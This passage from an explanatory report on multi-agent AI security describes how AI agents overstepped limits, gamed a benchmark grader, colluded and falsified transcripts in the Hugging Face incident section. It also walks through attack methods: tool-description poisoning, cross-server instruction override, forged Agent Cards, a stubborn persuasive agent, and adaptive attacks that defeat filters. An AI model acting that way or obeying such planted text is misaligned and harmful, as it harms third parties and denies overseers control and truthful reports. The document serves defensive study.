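A poisoned description can also change how an agent uses other servers' tools. If the payments agent is connected to both the currency server and the bank's server, it reads both servers' descriptions in the same context. An attacker could write in the currency server's description that the bank's payment tool requires a different account number. Microsoft calls this cross-server instruction override. The bank's server would work correctly and log a valid request, so an investigator who examined only that server would find nothing wrong.

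Tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may both offer a tool called "search", and an agent can confuse them. The specification recommends that clients distinguish such tools, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. The client has to choose the identifier because a server can call itself anything. Distinct names prevent the confusion, but they don't remove the hostile sentence from the context.

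A server can also wait until someone has approved a tool and then change its description. A client can detect this by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole definition. If d₀ is the definition that a person approved, d the current one and H the hash function, the client accepts the tool only if

H(d) = H(d₀).

The check blocks a tool whose description has changed until somebody reviews the new text. It doesn't detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps the same description, such as a currency server that starts copying customers' data.

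The server might also show reviewers a harmless list. The specification says a tool list must not vary between connections but may depend on the caller's credentials, so a reviewer and a customer can legitimately receive different tools. A malicious server could also ignore the rule. The company should therefore compare hashes for the account its agent uses, not for a test account.

### Six attacks on A2A

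In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks on a system built from the A2A project's official samples. A host agent received the user's requests and sent tasks to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance by changing its instructions, tools and cards. They then repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a filtering product, between the user and the system.

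| Attack | Mechanism | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCard spoofing | Forged near-copies compete with a genuine card | 82% to 83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | An agent has abilities that its card leaves out | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open task flooding | Many tasks wait for a reply that never comes | 100% | 85% to 91% |
| Cycle overflow | Subtasks keep sending work back to each other | 100% | 66% to 73% |
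| Agent-side request forgery | A remote agent opens a link to its own internal systems | 100% | 23% to 48% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | A returned document contains a script | 100% | 91% to 94% |

The ranges cover the three domains. For spoofing, each figure is also an average over several models.

In the spoofing test, a model had to pick the one genuine card from among ten forgeries. Random guessing would fail 10 times out of 11, or about 91% of the time, so the models did only slightly better than chance. The forgeries were valid and differed only subtly from the original, so a person might also struggle to tell them apart. The result strongly supports verifying a card's origin by some means other than its text.

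The capability cloaking attack counted as successful if the system did not detect the hidden abilities, and the attack succeeded every time. It also lowered scores on harmless tasks from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

Some of the other 100% figures count attacks as successful even if they did no actual harm. A script attack succeeded if a document containing a marked test script reached the client, whether or not a browser ran it. The test for request forgery was stricter and required the remote agent to follow the link and return a secret marker from the internal resource.

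Li and colleagues compare three of the attacks to older ones on websites and networks. Task flooding resembles attacks that exhaust a server with unfinished connections, and the forged requests and injected scripts closely resemble web attacks. In agent systems, however, a host agent may relay the attack. In request forgery, the user is the attacker, and the host passes the user's link to a remote agent that can reach systems the user can't, which makes the remote agent a confused deputy.

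Attacks on another agent protocol, ANP, had similar results, succeeding in 98% to 100% of trials. Three of the attacks also worked every time on a system built with LangGraph. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to a peculiarity of A2A. But sample code leaves out many controls that a business would add, so the study shows what happens when developers rely on the defaults and provides much less evidence about how a hardened system would perform.

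### Agent Cards on the public internet

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for such attacks in practice. They probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards, about one per 116,000 domains. Two people labelled the cards independently, agreed on 300 and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The malicious card advertised an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its otherwise ordinary marketing text included a claim that the agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. The claim contains no obvious command, and a person might dismiss it as advertising, but an orchestrator could treat it as guidance. The researchers did not show that any orchestrator had obeyed it.

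The survey covered only cards at the standard address on public domains, so it would have missed any in private registries. The labels were also based only on the cards' text, so a cloaked agent with a harmless card would count as benign. Public evidence of attacks through Agent Cards is therefore limited, though attackers may have had little reason to use them because so few exist.

The researchers also tested whether a separate model without tools could screen the cards. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged almost half of the benign ones. A company that used Haiku this way would reject so many legitimate agents that its staff might start ignoring the warnings.

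### Registries and the Ox Security survey

Most companies get tools from a registry, a catalogue where developers publish MCP servers and other add-ons. One common add-on is an agent skill, a set of written instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with scripts. A malicious publisher can list an add-on with a poisoned description and wait for users to install it.

Microsoft counts 99 CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws) for MCP-related software in 2025. This software is still new, and the count doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers used. It may also miss much of the new risk, since a hostile tool description can work without any flaw in the program that loads it. Coalition for Secure AI (2026) similarly distinguishes conventional threats that MCP amplifies from new ways to attack. It reports that data leaks have already occurred in systems that use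 MCP and agents.

In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a survey of 542,207 open-source components by Ox Security, which sells security products and so benefits from concern about such components. Between July and October, the company examined MCP servers, agent skills and packages from the npm and PyPI software registries.

Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code during installation or import. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 0% ran code during installation or import. A skill consists largely of text and may have no installation step in which to run code, so the 0% is weak evidence that skills are safer. Ox also reports that 44% of skills contained instructions to send data out.

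These percentages describe only flagged components, so they don't show how common poisoning is in a registry. The article doesn't give the number of flagged servers. If Ox had flagged 1% of all MCP servers, for example, the 22% would amount to about one server in 450. The survey also didn't measure how often agents followed the instructions.

Ox could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders can't verify the code, and that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed. Comparing hashes would not have helped with those servers, because there was no clean version to compare against. A company therefore has to examine the first version it installs as carefully as any later change.

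### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Users can extend it with skills from a public marketplace, ClawHub. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) describes how a model's output can directly trigger commands on the host computer.

Microsoft dates the launch to January 2026, though the project was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Microsoft says the launch led to more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours and that the project later gathered over 336,000 GitHub stars. Stars are bookmarks, so they show interest rather than how many people run the program.

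Security problems appeared almost at once. Microsoft reports that an early audit found 512 vulnerabilities, and that more than 1,800 instances exposed to the internet were leaking credentials within the first week. Microsoft doesn't say who produced either count or how. An audit can list flaws that nobody could exploit in practice, so the count of 512 is a poor measure of the danger to users.

Microsoft's figure of 336 malicious plugins has better support. The security company Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills around the beginning of February and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It traced 335 of them to a single campaign. Many of that campaign's skills included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually password-stealing software. The skill could contain only harmless-looking instructions while the malicious code was stored elsewhere.

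CVE-2026-25253 was a more conventional flaw. According to its public record, versions before 2026.1.29 took the address of a control server from a web link, connected to that server without asking the user, and sent it the user's access token. An attacker who got a user to click such a link could take over the agent and run commands through it. Browsers and remote-control programs have long had comparable flaws, but here the stolen token gave access to an agent that might already be logged in to the user's email and other accounts.

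The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, which asks for confirmation before connecting to a new control server. In February they also began checking ClawHub skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and blocking those it identified as malicious. They acknowledged that the scans could miss a skill that does harm only through plain-language instructions to the agent.

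## Group decisions and coordination failures

A company that can't fully trust any one agent may do better with several. If seven agents examined each change of bank details, a scan that deceived one might not deceive the others, and the majority could block the payment. This works only if the agents' errors are sufficiently independent, meaning that learning that one agent has failed barely changes the odds that the others have too.

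### When a vote helps

The benefit also depends on how the software combines the agents' outputs. Jamshidi and colleagues compared two rules in their study of OpenClaw. They put the probability that an attack compromises a single agent at p = 0.24. Under the first rule, the software carries out an action if any one agent proposes it, so extra agents never act as a check. If the agents fail independently, attacking several agents is equivalent to making repeated attempts on one. With seven agents, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.24)⁷, or about 0.85, and the paper reports 0.86.

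Under the second rule, a majority has to propose the action. With seven agents and independent failures, the probability is

P(majority) = Σ C(7, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from 4 to 7 and C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of seven. The result is about 0.06, a quarter of the risk with one agent. But if the seven agents always fail together, the vote changes nothing and the risk stays at 0.24.

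Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all seven agents have the same outcome in a share r of attacks and fail independently in the rest. In this simple model, r is the correlation between any two agents' failures.

| Correlation r | Any one of seven can trigger the action | Four of seven must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 1 (always coincide) | 0.24 | 0.24 |

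Correlation between agents helps the company under the first rule, because seven agents that behave alike give the attacker effectively one chance. Under the majority rule, it removes the protection of having several agents vote.

Jamshidi and colleagues describe the 0.86 as a rate observed in 800 trials. However, their method evaluates each agent separately and combines the results afterwards, so the agents could not influence one another. Such a procedure would produce a close match with the independence formula. The figure is better understood as a modelled result than as a measurement of seven agents working together.

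The paper's result for the majority rule is harder to accept. It reports that the risk rises with the number of agents, reaching 0.48 for seven. If each agent fails in 24% of trials, seven agents average 7 × 0.24 = 1.68 failures per trial. A successful attack needs at least four failures in the same trial, so attacks can succeed in at most 1.68 / 4 = 42% of trials, however the failures are spread across trials. Elsewhere the paper gives higher rates for its three models, between 31% and 37%. Those rates would allow a majority figure of 0.48, but they would also raise the any-agent figure to about 0.95. The comparison still supports requiring agreement before a risky action, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the benefit.

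### Why the Byzantine bound offers little comfort

Engineers studied groups with unreliable members long before language models existed. A component with a Byzantine fault can do anything, including sending different messages to different peers. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that, without signed messages, n components can guarantee agreement despite f such faults only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

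Fewer than one third of the components may therefore be faulty. Four agents can tolerate one faulty member, and seven can tolerate two.

An example with three agents shows why the limit exists. Suppose agent A tells B to approve a payment and tells C to reject it. When B and C compare what they heard, B can't tell whether A sent conflicting messages or C is misreporting what A sent, and C can't tell whether A or B is at fault.

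A consensus protocol guarantees that the honest agents will agree, but not that they will be right. If seven agents receive the same forged invoice and follow the protocol correctly, they can unanimously accept the wrong bank account even though none of them is faulty in the technical sense.

The bound also takes the number of faulty agents as given. Yang and colleagues note in their review of multi-agent security that shared models, prompts and evidence sources can make separate agents behave alike, so their agreement overstates the evidence. One hidden instruction could therefore compromise all seven agents at once. Even if each agent were compromised independently with probability p = 0.24, there would be a 22% chance that three or more of the seven were compromised, which exceeds the limit.

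In an open system, the fraction of malicious agents can change during a task. An attacker who controls two of seven agents has 29% of the group, and getting two more admitted raises that to 44%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a claim based on this fraction is incomplete unless the system controls who can join and what trust newly created agents inherit.

If all seven agents had to approve each payment, an attacker would need to deceive every one of them to steal money, but could stop all payments by compromising just one. Making the checks more independent usually helps more than raising the threshold, because seven readings of the same scan may add little to the first, while a phone call to the supplier provides a separate source.

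### One stubborn agent

Voting works best when agents form their judgments before they talk to each other. Many teams discuss first, which can spread one agent's error to the whole group. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) studies an attacker who controls an agent in such a discussion. The attacker can make the agent insistent and persuasive but can't rewrite the other agents' instructions, change who talks to whom, or speak out of turn.

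They use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to describe how people change their opinions in a group. Let sᵢ be agent i's opinion before the discussion, such as the probability it gives to a new bank account being genuine, and let bᵢ(t) be its opinion after t rounds. Then

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)].

The stubbornness γᵢ is how strongly agent i's original opinion influences it, αᵢ is how much it keeps its current opinion when it considers the others', and wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

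If the honest agents have no stubbornness, one agent that never changes its opinion eventually brings every agent connected to it to the same opinion. Giving that agent little weight slows the process but doesn't prevent it. Even honest agents that start out almost certain that its account is false will end up accepting it.

With some stubbornness, the honest agents settle on a compromise instead. Each gives its original opinion a weight of 1 − ψ and the final opinions of the agents it listens to a combined weight of ψ. This susceptibility ψ falls as either γ or α rises. If the attacker is the central agent in a star of N agents, its share of the group's average final opinion is

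1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N.

The table shows the results of this formula, and of the paper's formulas for other positions, for seven agents that weight all their peers equally. If all seven had equal influence, each would have a share of 14%.

| Susceptibility ψ | Attacker at the centre of a star | Attacker in a fully connected group | Attacker at the edge of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 18% | 15% |
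| 0.5 | 57% | 27% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 49% | 35% |

A compromised orchestrator is therefore much more dangerous than a compromised sub-agent. Adding honest agents reduces an attacker's share in either of the other positions, as long as those agents don't give the attacker extra weight, but the share of an attacker at the centre of a star never falls below ψ, however many are added.

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on star and fully connected networks of LLM agents, varying the model family, the task, the size of the group, and the number and position of the attackers. They report that the model closely matched the agents' behaviour and that a single stubborn, persuasive agent could take over a group. They acknowledge that the model's fixed weights leave out the effects of long or forceful messages. The model is thus more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how a particular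 group will decide.

Making honest agents more stubborn protects them from the attacker, but it also makes them less responsive to one another. At ψ = 0 no agent changes its opinion, so the group cannot correct a mistaken member or combine evidence that different members hold. Abedini and colleagues found that high stubbornness made consensus harder to reach, and that adding agents requires more computation. They propose a third approach, in which the system, as the discussion proceeds, lowers the weight of agents that appear adversarial. In their experiments this worked even against attackers who adapted to it. Its weakness is probably that it would also lower the weight of a lone agent that has correctly spotted a forged invoice, since that agent too would disagree with everyone and keep its opinion.

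### Failures without an attacker

A group of agents can lead a correct minority to drop its view even without an attacker. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents estimating probabilities for a series of markets. In one case, agents with the correct view abandoned it after their peers criticized it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are individual cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

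Agents can pass on an accidental error without any record of where it came from, just as they can with a planted account number. If the document agent misreads a smudged digit in an invoice total, the payments agent receives the wrong total with no sign that the digit was smudged.

The usual reference for such failures is MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises it, the taxonomy sorts 1,642 records of agent runs from seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. They fall under three headings:

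- faults in the system's design, such as an agent that departs from its task's requirements or repeats steps
- misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring a colleague's input
- missing or inadequate verification of the result

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, but attributes them to a collection of just over 200 runs, so they may not describe the full set. The shares also don't measure how often teams fail, since a team that rarely failed could have the same mix of failures.

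The labels are also uncertain because a language model assigned them across the full collection. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, compared several models as judges of failed runs and found that they could disagree about what had gone wrong, even when given the same evidence and definitions. It also found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so ordinary monitoring, which looks for crashes and error codes, would record them as successes.

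An attack can cause the same symptoms. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for agent teams, links several MAST categories, including withheld information and ignored input, to prompt injection. If the document agent never reported a warning on an invoice, an investigator can't tell from that alone whether the agent made a mistake or followed hidden instructions.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion and proposes redundancy and consensus as a remedy. That should help with random errors, such as the misread digit, if the agents make them independently, but it will do much less for design faults. If the company forgets to tell its agents that credit notes reduce the amount owed, seven agents with the same instructions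 will all overpay and report full agreement.

Agents can also deadlock, with each waiting for another to act. Suppose the payments agent locks a supplier's record until the orchestrator confirms a payment. The orchestrator is waiting for the voice agent to reach the supplier, but the voice agent can't look up the phone number because the record is locked. None of the agents has made an error, yet all three will stay stuck until something else intervenes. Programmers have long prevented deadlocks by having programs request locks in a fixed order or give up after a time limit.

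*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* lists competition for locks, conflicting writes and reads of outdated information among the faults found in agent deployments. It also cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working products that includes runaway loops and endless retries. Language models make deadlocks harder to detect because agents can agree in free text to wait for one another, which leaves no lock for the software to find. A time limit may then be the only protection.

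*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) questions how far MAST applies when agents belong to different parties, since Cemri and colleagues studied systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. When each agent keeps its own records and serves its own client, some MAST categories no longer arise, and others change meaning. For example, the company's document agent should tell its own orchestrator the highest price the company would pay, but should withhold that figure from a supplier's agent. A monitor therefore has to take into account whom each agent works for before it can classify withheld information as a fault.

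### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented coordination failure among agents arose from a test that OpenAI launched on 8 July 2026. Tens of thousands of agents attempted ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found one another, began to cooperate, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

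The main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. It reports that one agent left a request for help on an unsanctioned message board on the evening of 8 July, and that more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

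Most of the agents that looked for shortcuts had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The company found that its agents rarely gave up and some turned to riskier strategies as they worked longer.

The group then kept going because of a false belief about the grader. Agents had quickly found an illegitimate way to produce the correct flags, which would have been enough to pass. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym, which says that the grader also checks how an agent obtained its flag. OpenAI's own version had no such check, but agents repeated the claim on the board as established fact and spent days trying to get around the supposed check. The attack on Hugging Face grew out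 of this work, and OpenAI says the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

One agent also became the group's orchestrator, though nobody had appointed it. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this one. The agents developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage their projects. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others.

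The agents still had trouble coordinating. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's output was blocking a queue others needed, and that requests to pause had gone unanswered. In another case, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and stopped. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that agents did not consistently distrust goals from their peers, which fits the experiments on peer pressure described earlier.

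Many of the 1,200 agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and that none did. The agents ran on a small number of models, faced the same kind of test and read the same board, so their judgements were far from independent, and having so many potential checkers provided little protection.

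People at OpenAI also failed to pass on what they knew. Agents had built an earlier message board in May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity late that month. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not learn the significance of that activity. Repairs made after the incident unintentionally erased the board, but the evaluations resumed and agents soon built another.

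In Yang and colleagues' terms, interaction at least amplified the failure. AI models have long cheated on tests, and a lone agent can do it. But Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone. A stricter test would repeat the evaluation with the same agents but no way for them to communicate. OpenAI believes the agents' tendency to seek out other agents generalised from training in which they were allowed to cooperate. If so, instructing agents to work alone may not be enough to stop this behaviour.

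### What remains disputed about the incident

Accounts of the motive differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have considered this cheating. The reasoning published in August contradicts the claim about cheating, since agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the grader worked, not to steal answers.

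The two explanations may apply to different stages. Looking for solutions explains why agents first turned to outside services, while interest in the grader explains why agents that already had correct flags continued. OpenAI's account includes evidence for both, and the 700 agents may have had different motives.

The outside investigation also had limits. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. The investigation's scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

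The investigators worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which were too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. The counts of participants and messages are probably roughly right, but conclusions about what the agents under investigation were trying to do depend more heavily on the AI analysis.

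Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he doubts that will be true of future investigations.

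## Defences and what they cost

The company could try to stop the forged invoice at several points. It could choose a model trained to ignore instructions in documents, filter incoming material, keep the planning agent from reading scans, have ordinary software refuse the payment, check the agents' messages, or ask a clerk to review the payment. Each defence reduces the work completed, takes time or costs money, and how well it appears to work depends on how hard the testers tried to get past it.

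### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Developers often test a defence only with fixed attacks, which makes it look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to the defence. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

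An automated program repeatedly proposed attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next batch. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. On a selection of scenarios, the program succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a required step before the user's own, so repeating the user's request didn't help.

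Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence and gave it ample computing power. Against filters, the attack program also received the filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. The rates therefore show what a determined attacker can achieve, but are a poor guide to how often a casual one would succeed. All 12 defences rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack. The study did not test designs that keep the planning model away from outside text.

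### Training the model

In adversarial training, a developer collects attacks that work on a model and trains the model to complete the user's task despite them. The defence needs no extra software when the agent runs, but attackers may find methods the training didn't include. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues raised to 96%.

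Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that generate attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same two small models and 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. On Llama-3.1-8B the difference was small, with 1,783 for PISmith and 1,671 for RL-Hammer.

The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised training had the model imitate recorded correct behaviour, while reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They tested the trained models on 40 other tasks with three new kinds of attack. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

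| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |

The larger set gave weaker protection in three of the four setups, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. Only the first row shows a substantial gap. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen model.

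He et al. suggest that the generators kept reusing a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both generators have checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

Their own generator, PIPETTE-Red, gives an extra reward for new techniques. A language model describes how each successful attack misleads the agent, and the software reduces these descriptions to a list of recurring techniques. The extra reward for an attack is

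r = s × (1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise, and E is a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the known techniques explain it. A reworded copy of an old attack therefore earns almost nothing.

PIPETTE-Red found 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, even more than PISmith, and training on them gave the best protection in all four setups, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. Variety is a plausible explanation, but the researchers had not checked the model that assigns E against human judgement, and they do not claim to have shown that variety was the only cause.

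Standard adversarial training can also make an agent less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training but only 15.5% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, probably because it learned to stop whenever a document contained anything like an instruction. The full PIPETTE method therefore rewards the model for producing tokens that would be more likely if it had been told to ignore the planted text than if it had been told to obey it. After this training, the two small models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, and Qwen3-4B's average time per task rose by at most 0.62 seconds in any of the four task groups.

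He and colleagues also tested the full method on three models with attack programs that made about 250 attempts per task. The programs succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model and program, compared with 7.5% to 92.5% before training.

This only partly answers *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attack programs learned from failed attempts, but they used a small model to write attacks and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE. They also succeeded against MetaSecAlign at most 12.5% of the time, compared with 96% in the earlier study. They were probably weaker than the attacks in that study, although the two studies may have tested different versions of MetaSecAlign.

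A company that uses a closed model can't train it this way and has to rely on the model's developer to do so. The developer's published figures on prompt injection may not cover the way the company uses the model.

### Filtering text and images

A text filter is usually a small model that classifies each incoming passage as safe or suspicious and withholds the suspicious ones from the agent. It is easy to add, but if it withholds a whole invoice because of one suspicious line, the agent can't pay the genuine charges.

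Using Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, He and colleagues measured this loss. The last column of the table gives Nasr and colleagues' results for the same defences, mostly on other models.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack | User's tasks completed without attack | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% | Not applicable |
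| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% | 71% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% | 76% to 95% |

PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters of this kind. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from planted text. The second run made tasks take two to three and a half times as long. Attackers who knew how MELON worked could write text that had no effect during the second run, which raised their success rate from 76% to 95%.

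Filters are still useful against attackers who don't adapt, and these may include most people who send hostile invoices in bulk. A company can add one cheaply if something else protects the payments.

Images need different filters, and transcribing them first helps only in some cases, as described earlier. Another option is to compare two views of the same page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested two such checks on agents that use a browser. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and the other asked a second model whether the first model had found the right item.

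The researchers defeated both the code check and the second model. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, which the agent would normally click away. The code check caught simple banners that the page labelled as advertisements, but missed banners that supplied their own code. The second model couldn't reliably tell forged notices from real ones without blocking harmless pages. Computed pixel changes also got past the checks, even at a setting that produced many false alarms. The second model also raised token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

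In *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025) propose a cross-agent multimodal provenance framework, which filters inputs and keeps a shared record of their sources. One agent checks text, and another extracts words and metadata from images, looks for anomalies, and blurs suspicious regions. A ledger records the source and a trust score for each piece of text or image region. The software checks this ledger before every model call, and a final agent checks the output before it reaches another agent or a tool.

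The paper reports that the framework detected 94% of multimodal injections, compared with 52% for keyword filtering and 66% for safety training. A measure of how strongly untrusted content influenced the output fell from 0.24 to 0.07, and accuracy on harmless tasks was 96%. However, the paper names no dataset, gives no number of test cases and describes no adaptive attack. It also doesn't report separate results for text and images, so the image filter could be weak despite the 94% overall detection rate.

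Part of the design reduces the attention the model gives to untrusted material, which would be hard to do with a closed commercial model because outsiders normally can't control its attention. Carrying source labels through every handoff is a sound idea, but the published test is weak evidence for the detection rate.

### A planner that never reads the invoice

Some designs limit the harm a model can do if it obeys planted text. In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work but never receives outside material. A quarantined model reads that material but can't call tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds labels that record where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the design.

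1. The clerk asks the system to pay the March invoices. The privileged model receives only this request and the list of tools, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches a scan, it asks the quarantined model for the amount and the account number.
3. The interpreter stores each answer with a label that lists its sources and who may read it.
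4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules.

An instruction in the scan can make the quarantined model return a false account number, but it can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model has already written the program and doesn't receive what the quarantined model returns.

The labels deal with the false number. Let S(v) be the set of sources of a value v. If the program computes a new value from a and b, the new value inherits both sets:

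S(f(a, b)) = S(a) ∪ S(b).

A rule for payments could then be:

allow pay(account, amount) only if S(account) ⊆ {clerk, supplier register} and amount ≤ order total.

Account X came from the scan, so its label is {scan} and the interpreter blocks the payment. The interpreter attaches the label, so the label stays the same whether the quarantined model copied the number, reformatted it or described it as confirmed. This keeps the information about the number's source that ordinary summaries lose. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the same protection for an email when an attacker has tried to change the recipient.

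Under this rule, a fraudster can still inflate an amount up to the order total. If someone has already added account X to the supplier register, the rule lets the payment through. Like the lock on supplier records described earlier, it also delays legitimate changes of account.

In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 1.7%. It also lowered the share of tasks completed, from 61.9% to 57.7% without an attack and from 44.5% to 37.1% during one. With Llama-3.1-8B, CaMeL completed about as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. The attacks were not designed for CaMeL, so these figures don't measure how well it would work against an attacker who knew the company's rules and looked for values they allow.

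Some jobs don't fit the design. If the clerk asks the system to do whatever a supplier's letter requires, the privileged model can't plan the work without reading the letter. In long tasks, values may also come to depend on so many sources that strict rules block most actions, and staff then have to add exceptions.

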